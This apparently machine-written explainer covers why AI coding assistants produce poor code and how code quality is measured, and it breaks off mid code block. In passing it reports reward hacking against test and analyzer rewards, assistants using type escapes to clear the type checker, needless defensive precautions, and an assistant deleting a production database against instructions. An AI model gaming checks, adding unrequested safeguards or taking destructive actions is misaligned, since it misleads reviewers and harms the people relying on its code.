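# The quality floor of AI coding assistants: poor outputs, their causes, and whether newer models produce fewer of them

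## How coding assistants are trained and what a quality floor is

A coding assistant is a large language model, with the software around it, that writes or changes program code on request. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and they can write code because code is text. Early assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which came out in 2021, mostly finished the line or function that a programmer had begun. A coding agent can also read files, run commands and edit a codebase over many steps without waiting for a request each time. A programmer can give it a bug report and get back a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer of the project reviews and then merges or rejects.

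The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the system prompt (standing instructions), the tools, the settings, and the parts of the codebase the model sees at each step. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The same model can write sound code in one harness and poor code in another that cuts long files in half, so a bad output may come from the harness rather than the model.

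OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) tested seven leading models on 100 expert-written tasks in large, unfamiliar codebases. The tasks were chosen because they are hard for current models, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%.

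Capable coding assistants still produce code that experienced programmers would reject, and programmers disagree about whether the worst of it has improved. They disagree partly about what counts as bad code, which depends on who or what is checking it.

### What each kind of check catches and misses

Take a short Python function that looks up the price of an order:

```python
def price(order_id: str) -> float:
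    try:
        return fetch_order(order_id).price
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

If the database is down, this function returns zero and the customer pays nothing.

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test that looks up an existing order passes here, and the fault stays hidden unless someone wrote a test with the database down. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes what happened when the EvalPlus project multiplied the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, by 80. Measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%, and the ranking of the models changed. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found tests that did so by enforcing implementation details that the task description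 never mentioned. Other tests barely covered the requested feature, so incomplete fixes passed.

A type checker checks, before the code runs, that each value is used as the type it is declared to be. It can catch a customer's name passed where a number belongs without a test. The function above is declared to return a `float`, a decimal number, and zero counts as one, so the checker reports nothing. It cannot catch a wrong value of the right type. Programmers and models can also use a type escape, a construct that suppresses the error message without correcting the mismatch.

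Linters scan the text of a program for suspicious patterns, such as unused variables or overlong functions. Pylint, a common linter for Python, warns about the catch-all `except Exception`, but it gives the same warning where returning a default is the right decision, because it only matches a pattern and has no information about billing. More complex static analyzers, which also examine code without running it, look for security holes with uneven results. Kadam cites a trial in which the analyzer CodeQL found 27 of 120 manually confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code. Automatic measures of complexity are also weak indicators of quality. Across 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, they carried little information beyond the size of the function.

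A human reviewer who knows the billing system will see at once that an outage must not make orders free. Reviewers can also judge whether code is idiomatic, meaning written the way skilled users of that language and codebase would write it, and whether the change should be made at all. Anthropic treats expert judgment as the gold standard for grading but lists cost and slowness as drawbacks. Expert judgment can also be wrong. In a user study by Perry and colleagues that Kadam describes, people who had help from an AI assistant wrote markedly less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure.

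Because human reviewers are expensive, researchers often ask another language model to grade the code. The evidence that this works is weak, at least for readability. On one benchmark, the models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). In separate work, model graders changed their scores when someone merely renamed variables or added comments.

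### The stages of training and what each rewards

Coding assistants are first trained to predict existing text, including a great deal of public code. The model is given the beginning of a file, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. This rewards resemblance to code that people have already written, including its mistakes. If a bug is common in the training data, predicting it lowers the penalty. Asare and colleagues, whose work Kadam summarizes, recreated situations in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ programs, and found that Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the fix.

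A model fresh from this stage continues text and does not reliably follow requests. Developers next tune it to human preferences, usually after some supervised fine-tuning, which means further prediction on demonstrations of good answers. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) names two common methods of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In RLHF, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* such that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is

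1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A one-point lead means that raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the main model to produce answers with high scores. DPO uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

Either way, training rewards code that looks good to a reader who may never run it and will almost certainly never maintain it. Singhal and colleagues found that gains in reward under RLHF came largely from longer answers. This may be related to long-winded code, but Kadam notes that nobody has directly studied the link to code quality.

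The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. In RL, a model produces attempts at a task and developers adjust it towards those that score well. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes, such as whether the tests pass. In a widely used version, the model makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt is scored by its reward minus the group's average. If passing earns 1, failing earns 0 and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts get +0.75 and the failures get −0.25 (many implementations then rescale these numbers). If all eight pass, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however much the attempts differ in clarity. The order lookup above would earn the full reward from any test suite that never takes the database down, which is how such a reward can come to favour one coding style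 over another.

Developers can try to reward quality itself, but they need a way to compute it. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, devotes a section to quality-oriented rewards. *CodeScaler* (2026), which proposes a learned reward model for code, reports that earlier models of that kind struggled to match rewards from running the code, and often suffered from unstable training and reward hacking (scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure). Automatic measures of quality are also open to reward hacking. Kadam's review includes research in which RL-trained models learned to write trivial code, which gives an analyzer little to flag.

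These stages make up the published recipe. Leading labs disclose few details of their own training, and some surely mix or repeat the stages.

### Three readings of "quality floor"

The quality floor is how bad an assistant's worst outputs are on a given mix of tasks. Measuring it requires a more precise definition, because "worst outputs" can mean at least three things.

One measure of the quality floor is a low quantile of quality over many runs, such as the score that the bottom 10% of outputs do not exceed. Another is the share of outputs below an acceptable standard, such as the share of pull requests that a maintainer would refuse. A third is the severity of the worst outputs, in points below the standard or in damage done.

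Suppose a panel scores code from 0 to 100. (A single score is a simplification, since code can be correct but insecure, or fast but unreadable.) An older model produces ten outputs scoring 45, 48, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60, 62 and 65, with a mean of 55. A newer model produces nine outputs scoring 85 and one scoring 30, with a mean of 79.5.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
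| Mean | 55 | 79.5 | newer |
| 10th percentile | 45 | 30 | older |
| 20th percentile | 48 | 85 | newer |
| Outputs below 40 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | older |
| Outputs below 50 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | newer |
| Outputs below 70 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | newer |
| Worst output | 45 | 30 | older |
| Average shortfall of outputs below 50 | 3.5 | 20 | older |

If the floor is defined as a quantile, it fell at the bottom tenth but rose by 37 points at the bottom fifth. The share of outputs below standard also depends on where the standard is set. A maintainer would reject one in ten of the newer model's outputs whether the minimum score is 40 or 70, but would reject none of the older model's outputs at 40 and all of them at 70. The older model does better here on severity, measured by either the single worst output or the average shortfall below 50.

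So two programmers can look at the same twenty outputs, both be right about them, and still disagree about whether the floor has risen. Which reading matters depends on what happens to the code next. Someone who reviews every change and discards the bad ones is mostly affected by the share of outputs below standard, while someone who lets an agent merge its own work has to worry about how severe the failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) makes this distinction using a case much like the newer model's, in which an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

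A score out of 100 also hides how severe a failure is. An output that scores 30 might be ugly, or it might delete data, as Replit's assistant did when it wiped a production database against instructions. Rabanser and colleagues separately measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. They multiply the frequency by the average weight to calculate risk. They exclude risk from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a good average score.

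### Why a benchmark average cannot show the floor

Most published results are averages, and very different sets of outputs can have the same average. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, publishes *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that grades whether a change is fit to merge. This is closer to measuring quality than most benchmarks come. Each solution earns a weighted score across many criteria, or zero if it fails a blocking one. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 45.5%. That score could come from solutions that are nearly all mediocre, or from a set in which a little under half are excellent and the rest are unusable.

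Something like the second pattern does occur. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, the average success rate is 50%, and the chance of succeeding three times in a row on a randomly chosen task is (1 + 0 + 0.125) / 3, or 37.5%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average but would succeed three times in a row only 12.5% of the time.

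Pass-or-fail scoring loses more information because it removes differences in severity before the scores are averaged. A failed attempt scores zero whether it misspelled a name or corrupted a table, and a passing attempt scores one however poorly the code reads.

Some benchmarks now also report consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models simple questions, none about writing software. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on all 16 tries (four at each of four close variants of a question), the top five averaged 85.8%. The questions were built from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the drop isn't an estimate for everyday use. It also measures only how often models fail, not how badly.

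The mix of tasks matters too. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeed 79% of the time when they monitor training runs, but 25% of the time when they write the software that runs a finished model for its users. A team that mostly writes such software would get a poor idea of its own floor from an average of the two rates.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, yet the best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Most of the improvement is probably real, but the benchmark has too much error to detect a failure rate of one in a hundred.

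Rare failures also take many runs to detect. If one output in ten is terrible, ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If one in a hundred is terrible, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. METR reports the length of task at which it predicts an agent will succeed 50% or 80% of the time. It doesn't report a figure for 99%, because that would need many more tasks and a few broken ones could change the result substantially. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, since the 50% and 80% trends do. This is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates into the part of the distribution where the floor lies.

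## Unidiomatic, bloated and over-defensive code

Much of the assistant-written code that reviewers reject runs and passes its tests, but it contains more than the task needed or puts the change in the wrong place. Reviewers object because someone has to read and maintain all of it, and because some of the extra code hides faults.

### Checks for conditions that cannot occur

Breadth-first search is a standard method for finding shortest routes through a network. Suppose a transit company wants to know how many stops each station is from the nearest depot. The search starts at all the depots at once (distance 0), moves to their neighbours (distance 1), then to the neighbours of those, and so on. In Python:

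```python
from collections import deque

def stops_from_depot(graph, depots):
    dist = {d: 0 for d in depots}
    queue = deque(depots)
    while queue:
        node = queue.popleft()
        for nxt in graph[node]:
            if nxt not in dist:
                dist[nxt] = dist[node] + 1
                queue.append(nxt)
    return dist
```

Here `dist` holds the distances found so far, and `queue` holds the stations whose neighbours the search has yet to examine. The same search in the style that reviewers complain about looks like this:

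```python
def stops_from_depot(graph, depots):
    if not graph or not depots:
        return {}
    dist = {}
    queue = deque()
    for d in set(depots):
        if d in graph:
            dist[d] = 0
            queue.append(d)
    while queue:
        node = queue.popleft()
        for nxt in graph.get(node, []):
            if nxt not in graph:
                continue
            if nxt not in dist:
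                dist[nxt] = dist[node] + 1
                queue.append(nxt)
            elif dist[nxt] > dist[node] + 1:  # a shorter path?
                dist[nxt] = dist[node] + 1
                queue.append(nxt)
    return dist
```

The example follows one that a programmer posted online in 2025. The two programs here, like those in the post, imitate the styles of an older and a newer model and are not recorded outputs. The short program in the post was broken, to illustrate the programmer's point that older models wrote readable code that often failed.

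The last branch of the long version, which handles finding a shorter path to a station that already has a distance, can never run. The queue starts with only depots, all at distance 0. Whenever the search takes the front station, at distance *d*, it adds new stations to the back at distance *d* + 1, so stations leave the queue in order of distance. A station that already has a distance is either a depot or got its distance from a station that left the queue no later than the current one, at distance *d* or less. Its distance is therefore at most *d* + 1, so the branch's condition is always false.

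A reviewer has to work this out before deleting the branch. The branch could also mislead a reader into thinking that the links here have different lengths, because Dijkstra's algorithm, a related method for networks where they do, needs such a branch. The empty list in `graph.get(node, [])` is also useless, since two other checks already keep unknown stations out of the queue.

The checks that can run are worse, because they can cause silent failures, in which the program runs and returns a plausible but wrong result. For five stations in a line with a depot at each end, the correct distances to the nearest depot are 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. If someone misspells the second depot's name, the short program stops with an error that names the bad station. The long one skips the depot and returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

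Some checks like these are right, for instance where strangers type in the station names. Whether a precaution is needless depends on facts outside the function. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respond to such facts, using 200 pairs of tasks in 50 open-source repositories. The tasks in each pair differ by one fact. In one pair, the agent must use `int.bit_count()`, which was added in Python 3.10. In the first version, the project supports nothing older, so a fallback for older Pythons is useless. In the second, according to a note in the file, the code is copied by another tool that still runs on Python 3.8, so a fallback makes sense.

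When the evidence made a precaution unnecessary, agents still took it in 11.2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58.7% with Claude Opus 5, and the other six models fell in between. These figures include extra test runs, backups and requests for confirmation as well as code. In the 50 pairs closest to the search example, the project rules the failure out completely. Agents took the precaution in 30.2% of these runs on average, compared with 39.2% when the failure was possible, so the deciding fact changed their behaviour only a little. They did much better when the instruction stated how much checking to do, with the rate falling from 78.5% to 26.4%. Luo and colleagues note that part of the difference may arise because agents always see the instruction but may overlook a fact in the repository.

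Of the runs with needless precautions, 92.7% still passed the tests. Twenty developers rated 800 passing runs without knowing which model had produced them. They would have accepted without changes 38% of the outputs with needless precautions and 78% of those without.

Agents also change code that needs no change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the reported problem no longer exists, and even strong agents frequently modified the correct code. Telling them that they could leave the code alone helped, but they then also left some partly fixed code unrepaired. Similarly, instructions against over-defensive code can make agents omit precautions that the code needs.

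### Error masking

Python signals a failure by raising an exception, which stops the current function and passes the error up to the code that called it, then to the code that called that, until something catches it. Error masking means catching a failure and carrying on with a default value, so that nobody sees it. The order lookup that returned a price of zero did this, and so does this code from an airline's booking system:

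```python
def seats_sold(db, flight_id):
    try:
        query = "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM bookings WHERE flight_id = ?"
        return db.execute(query, (flight_id,)).fetchone()[0]
    except Exception as err:
        logger.warning("Could not count bookings, using 0: %s", err)
        return 0

def seats_left(db, flight):
    return flight.capacity - seats_sold(db, flight.id)
```

Suppose a plane has 180 seats and the airline has sold 171. Under heavy load, the counting query times out while new bookings still go through. `seats_sold` returns 0, `seats_left` computes 180 − 0, and the website offers 180 seats when only nine are left. If 30 people buy tickets before the query recovers, the airline has sold 201 seats. The next successful call to `seats_left` returns −21, so the error shows up far from the line that caused it.

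Zero can now mean either "no bookings" or "unknown", and `seats_left` can't distinguish between them. The logged warning helps only if someone reads it in time.

Now suppose a typo makes the query refer to a table called `booking`, which doesn't exist. The query always fails, so every call returns 0. A test that creates a new flight and checks that it has zero bookings would still pass. Without the `try` block, the test would fail immediately with an error naming the missing table.

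The fix is to delete the `try` and `except` so that the exception reaches code that can handle it appropriately. The page that sells tickets should stop selling, while a page that shows a "selling fast" badge can catch the error and leave the badge out. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering agents, similarly describes good error handling as catching expected failures at the correct layer and not swallowing unexpected ones.

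Complaints about over-defensive code are common. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in a post that Luo and colleagues cite that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions". Training that scores code by whether it passes tests may encourage this habit. Type escapes suppress type-checker errors much as `except Exception` suppresses crashes.

### Needless wrappers and fast paths

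A wrapper is a function that does little except call another function. Suppose a maintainer changes a program to round prices to the nearest cent instead of always rounding down, and asks an agent to update the tests. A poor answer keeps both behaviours:

```python
def to_cents(amount, new_rounding=True):
    return round(amount * 100) if new_rounding else int(amount * 100)

def to_cents_old(amount):
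    return to_cents(amount, new_rounding=False)
```

The tests now call `to_cents_old` and pass as before. The program that customers use rounds the new way, and no test covers the new rounding. The codebase has also gained an option that nobody wanted, and later programmers will hesitate to remove it because something calls it.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classes this fault as "unwarranted abstraction". In its example, an agent added wrappers for outdated behaviour to a deployment script when it could have updated the existing function. Luo and colleagues found similar cases in the logs they used to design their benchmark. From 18,922 sessions of ordinary development work, they extracted 5,574 stretches in which an agent took more precautions than the evidence called for. Some agents kept the old code as a fallback after the user had asked for a replacement, and others added a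 compatibility layer after the user had accepted that old programs would break.

A fast path is a shortcut for an easy case:

```python
def order_total(prices):
    if not prices:
        return 0
    if len(prices) == 1:
        return prices[0]
    return sum(prices)
```

Python's `sum` already gives the right answer for an empty list and for a list of one number, so the last line is enough on its own. If someone later changes that line to add sales tax but leaves the shortcuts as they are, every order with a single item will go untaxed.

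*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance problems that coding agents fixed. The main remedy was caching (storing earlier results for reuse) in 20% of the fixes and an early exit or fast path in 6%. Both can be the right remedy, and the percentages don't show how many of these fixes the programs needed. But a cache returns outdated results unless something clears it when the data change, so a reviewer will want to see a measured speedup before accepting one.

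### Duplicated helpers

A helper is a small function that other code calls to do a routine job, such as formatting a date. If an agent writes a second helper for the same job, anyone who later fixes a bug in the first has to know to check the second too.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, built 75 chains of five tasks in Python libraries. Later tasks needed functions that the agent had written in earlier ones. They ran four models in two harnesses and counted a function as reimplemented if the agent's new code did not call it but called at least 80% of the functions that the original function calls. For example, if `invoice_total` calls three functions to apply a discount, add tax and round the result, new code that calls those three directly instead of calling `invoice_total` counts as reimplementing it.

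By this measure, 13.8% of the chains contained a copy after the first task and 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely changed. The percentage cannot fall, because a chain stays counted once it contains a copy. Models differed widely. After five tasks in one of the harnesses, the figure was 25.3% for DeepSeek-v4.1-flash and 69.3% for Qwen3.7-plus.

Agents read the library's own functions less and less as the chains went on, which explains some of their failure to reuse them. But failing to find code doesn't explain why they also neglected their own earlier work. In every combination of model and harness, they opened at least 98.9% of the earlier functions they should have reused, yet called only 67% to 86% of them.

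Ma and colleagues also varied what Qwen3.7-plus was told about the functions it had written earlier. It called 30.0% of them when given no information, 29.2% when given their full source code, and 67.8% when given a short list of names and descriptions and encouraged to reuse them. Only the short list came with encouragement, so the experiment can't separate the two effects, but either would be easy to add to a harness.

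Human review is a weak defence against duplication. In *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), reviewers responded positively or neutrally to agents' pull requests even though they contained redundant logic. One likely reason is that a pull request shows only the changed lines, and the original helper function is in a file the reviewer has no reason to open.

### Bugs fixed at the wrong layer

A fault in one part of a program often shows up in another, and a fix can be made in either place. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All 19 failed the same 55 tasks, including 12 that looked easy because they needed at most ten changed lines in a single file. The paper compared the best agents' attempts at these 12 with the developers' own fixes. The agents found the right file every time, but in ten cases they misjudged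 where the fix belonged or how much it should cover.

One of these bugs was in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's dots per inch for display and keeps the original number separately. When a program saved such a figure and loaded it again, matplotlib stored the doubled number and then doubled it again, so 200 became 400 and then 800. The developers fixed this with three lines of code that store the original number instead. The best agent correctly traced the doubling, but it edited four files of display code to prevent it, even though the display code was correct and the fault was in how matplotlib saved the figure.

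Mehtiyev and Assunção picked these tasks because every agent had failed them, and the strongest model they studied was Claude Opus 4.5. The cases illustrate the fault well but don't show how often current agents commit it.

A fix can also be too narrow and still pass its tests. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent asked to make an old scheduling library run under Python 3, which had dropped some names the library used. The human developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests that existed then, but the agent's broke later, when new code relied on the missing names.

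### Disregard of a codebase's conventions

Many coding conventions are arbitrary. The guidelines for Microsoft's editor VS Code call for `event => {...}`, where many other projects write `(event) => {...}`. *ContextCov* (2026) uses this difference in a constructed example of working code that breaks a project's rules. If a maintainer accepts such code, the codebase ends up in several styles, and every reader has to check whether a difference in style marks a difference in meaning.

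Agents often break documented rules. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) turned projects' contribution policies into automated checks and found that GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, violated 44.7% of them. The policies cover documentation and the structure of commits (saved sets of changes) as well as code, so the figure overstates the problem for code alone. Agents also add mocks, which stand in for real components, to tests more often. Hora and Robbes, as summarized in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. A test full of mocks can pass even when the real components fail to work together.

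Other conventions protect a design decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a task from a C++ project whose warnings went to the screen from many places in the code. The agent had to write one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and picks the output stream (the channel that the text goes to), and then use it for every warning. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function:

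```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may reject the result.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the equivalent of this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may reject the result.\n";
```

`LOG_WARNING()` sends its text to `std::cerr`, the standard error stream, so the two programs print the same thing. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first version sends the whole warning there, but the second sends only the first line and still prints the rest to the screen. The programmer then has to find and correct every such place by hand.

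The purpose of this task was to have a single function decide where warnings go, but the model's patch leaves that decision scattered across the codebase. Under the maintainer's grading rules, this is a reason to reject the patch, although no test of the program's current behaviour could detect the fault. In another task, it would be fair to object that the patch works and that this future change may never come.

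### What developers complain about most

In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) catalogued 87 types of fault that developers attribute to AI, the most detailed list so far. They searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for commits in which developers blamed an AI tool for a mistake in the message, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They inspected all 914 matches by hand and confirmed 230; most of the others were false matches, duplicates or no longer accessible. They also read 299 shared ChatGPT conversations in which the model had apologized, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools. The commits yielded 51 types of fault, the conversations another 25 and the interviews the last 11.

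Code that does the wrong thing is the largest class, with 38.8% of the confirmed cases. Code that fails to build, or fails basic checks before it runs, makes up about a quarter. Code that is hard to read and maintain comes third, with 11.8%. Smaller classes cover user interfaces, configuration, testing, performance and documentation. The most common individual faults were unsuitable algorithms and calls to functions or attributes that don't exist, with about 70 cases each.

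Bloated and unidiomatic code is probably a bigger problem than these low numbers suggest, because the method is more likely to capture faults that people notice and bother to report. A developer who finds a needless check will probably delete it without naming Copilot in the commit message, and ChatGPT is unlikely to apologize for it. When Tufano and colleagues asked people directly, maintainability or readability came up in 95% of the interviews. The commits also predate the 2026 models, and agents that can build the code probably catch more of the calls to nonexistent functions before anyone sees them. The catalogue is useful for identifying the kinds of faults that occur, but unreliable for estimating how common they are.

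Assistants add unnecessary checks, but they also leave out ones that a program needs. Tufano and colleagues recorded 44 cases in which the code failed to handle an unusual input. In one conversation, a program crashed because a value that should have been a list was missing or of the wrong type, and ChatGPT proposed checking that the list exists. This may have been the right fix, but if the list should always have been there, the check hides the underlying bug.

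### Surface style and structure

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks, each taken from a real Python project. An agent starts from an old version of the project and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests of a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits later. For the tasks that models solved, Chen and colleagues compared the models' code with human code on two automatic measures: Pylint, a linter that checks for things like naming and line length, and the maintainability index, which is meant to capture structure.

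Of the 20 models tested, 15 scored better than the human code more often than not on Pylint, but all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index. Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn explicit local rules more easily than good overall structure. That fits the logging case, where each line is tidy but the fault is in how the lines relate to each other.

The index is a crude instrument, however. One common form of it is

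171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *G* − 16.2 ln *L*,

where *V* reflects the number and variety of symbols in the code, *G* counts the independent paths through it, and *L* is the number of lines. Ten extra paths cost 2.3 points, while doubling the number of lines costs 11.2 points through *L* alone. A low score can therefore mean long files more than tangled logic. The human versions also had an advantage, since developers had probably tidied the code over those months for reasons unrelated to the tests.

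The other result is that all 20 models tended to change fewer lines than the human developers did, which is harder to reconcile with complaints about bloat. Chen and colleagues suggest that the developers used the extra lines to structure the code better. The prompt may partly explain the difference, because it told the agent to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope. At the least, the result shows that bloat is not inevitable, and that the claim that AI code is too long needs separate evidence from the claim that it is poorly structured.

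### Programmers' accounts of 2026 models

Programmers' accounts are anecdotal evidence. Nobody controlled the tasks, the harness or the instructions, and people with bad experiences have more reason to write about them. But these accounts describe faults that benchmarks rarely score.

The most detailed account is a blog post, *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, by a programmer who works mostly in Python with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It reports that the models commonly write two to three times as much code as necessary, reinvent similar helpers in different files, give functions 10 to 20 arguments, and let files grow past 10,000 lines. In one session the agent took half an hour to write a few hundred lines, and the programmer then spent four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them. The post also says that improved written guidance for the agent is helping, and that GPT-5.6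 in its Ultra setting produced a good design for a hard problem when asked to look at it closely.

*On AI Coding and Its Discontents* relays a more alarming story from an anonymous senior engineer. Features the engineer generated with Claude Code crashed the company's product twice, and their boss threatened to fire them if it happened again. The engineer reported no comparable quality problems earlier in their career. This is a second-hand account of one person's experience, and it doesn't include how much code shipped without trouble.

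But some programmers with decades of experience consider the code fine on the whole, and no worse than plenty of human code they have had to maintain. Eight of the 20 people Tufano and colleagues interviewed thought many of the faults resemble those of human developers, and three compared them to the mistakes of junior programmers. Sixteen had at some point completely abandoned a solution from an AI tool, but all 20 said the tools considerably reduce the work of writing code by hand.

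## Workarounds for the type checker

Assistants can get a program past the type checker with a type escape, which leaves the mismatch in place. An escape is often a single word or comment, so reviewers can easily miss it, and the resulting failure may appear in a different file.

### How one escape spreads

A type checker examines each function using the declared types of the values that go in and come out. If a function takes a number, the checker confirms at every call that the argument is a number, then assumes inside the function that it is. Each conclusion therefore depends on other declarations being true. Nothing repeats these checks when the program runs. The compiler for TypeScript, a language that adds types to JavaScript, deletes the types and produces ordinary JavaScript, and Python mostly ignores them at run time. (Both languages' checkers also have some gaps that their designers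 left for convenience, so the guarantee is incomplete even without escapes.)

The broadest escape in TypeScript is the type `any`. A value of type `any` can stand in for a value of almost any other type, and the checker accepts whatever the code does with it:

```ts
const order: any = JSON.parse(text);
const total: number = order.price + order.shipping;
charge(order.card, total);
```

Here `JSON.parse` decodes a message from another system. If that system sends its prices as text, "20" and "5", JavaScript's `+` joins them into "205", and the customer may pay $205 instead of $25. The checker reports no error here or inside `charge`, because the second line declares that `total` is a number.

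*Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript*, a guide from typescript-eslint, a project that maintains lint rules for TypeScript, calls `any` "infectious" for this reason. It recommends `unknown` for data of uncertain shape. A variable of type `unknown` can also hold anything, but the checker rejects `order.price` until the program has tested what `order` contains. A test that the price is a number would have caught the text "20".

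### The main escapes and their fair uses

Each of these constructs has legitimate uses, so a count of escapes is not a count of faults.

| Construct | What the checker stops checking | A fair use |
|---|---|---|
| `any` (TypeScript), `Any` (Python) | Nearly everything done with the value, and often with values computed from it | Code partway through a move from untyped to typed |
| `x as T` (TypeScript), `cast(T, x)` (Python) | Whether `x` really has type `T` | The programmer has a fact the checker can't work out, such as which kind of element a web page contains |
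| `x!` (TypeScript) | Whether `x` is missing | An earlier line has already made sure that the value exists |
| `// @ts-ignore`, `// @ts-expect-error` (TypeScript) | All type errors on the next line | A library declares the wrong types for its own functions |
| `# type: ignore` (Python) | All type errors on that line, or one kind if the comment names it | The same |
| `x.unwrap()` (Rust) | Whether the code has handled a missing value | Tests, or a value that cannot be missing at that point |

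In TypeScript, a cast such as `x as T` does not convert the value. The compiler rejects some casts between unrelated types, such as from text to a number, but it allows `x as unknown as number`. The value is still text when the program runs. Python's `cast` also returns its argument unchanged.

If the library's maintainers correct their types, TypeScript reports an error at the `@ts-expect-error` comment because there is nothing left to suppress, and the programmer can delete it. A `@ts-ignore` comment produces no such error and will hide the next, unrelated error on that line. For this reason, typescript-eslint recommends `@ts-expect-error`, with a note explaining why it is there.

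### A missing field, from error message to crash

Suppose a shop emails receipts to its customers every night. Customers who sign up at the counter don't have to give an email address, so the field is optional, which TypeScript marks with a question mark:

```ts
interface Customer { name: string; email?: string }
interface Receipt { name: string; sendTo: string }

function makeReceipt(c: Customer): Receipt {
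  return { name: c.name, sendTo: c.email };
}
```

With strict checking on, the checker reports that type `string | undefined` is not assignable to type `string`. In other words, `email` may be text or may be missing, while a receipt needs text. An assistant that only has to clear the error can change one line:

```ts
  return { name: c.name, sendTo: c.email as string };
```

The build now passes, as does any test whose customers all have addresses. The code that sends the receipts is in another file:

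```ts
for (const r of receipts) {
  mailer.send(r.sendTo.toLowerCase(), `Thank you, ${r.name}`);
}
```

Suppose the program has 400 receipts to send one night, and the 12th customer has no address. It sends the first 11, then stops because it cannot read `toLowerCase` of `undefined`, and the 388 customers after the 12th get nothing. The error message points to the loop, which is correct according to its declared types. A programmer who starts there may add a check for a missing address, but a careful reviewer could reject the check as needless because the `Receipt` type marks the address as required.

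A proper repair has to settle what the shop does for customers without an address. If it prints their receipts, the types can include that case:

```ts
type Receipt =
  | { kind: "email"; name: string; sendTo: string }
  | { kind: "paper"; name: string };

function makeReceipt(c: Customer): Receipt {
  if (c.email === undefined) {
    return { kind: "paper", name: c.name };
  }
  return { kind: "email", name: c.name, sendTo: c.email };
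}
```

After the `if`, the checker can work out that `c.email` is text, so the last line needs no cast. The checker now also rejects the mailing loop, because a paper receipt has no `sendTo`. This second error is useful, since it leads the programmer to the other place that needs a change:

```ts
for (const r of receipts) {
  if (r.kind === "paper") {
    printer.print(r);
  } else {
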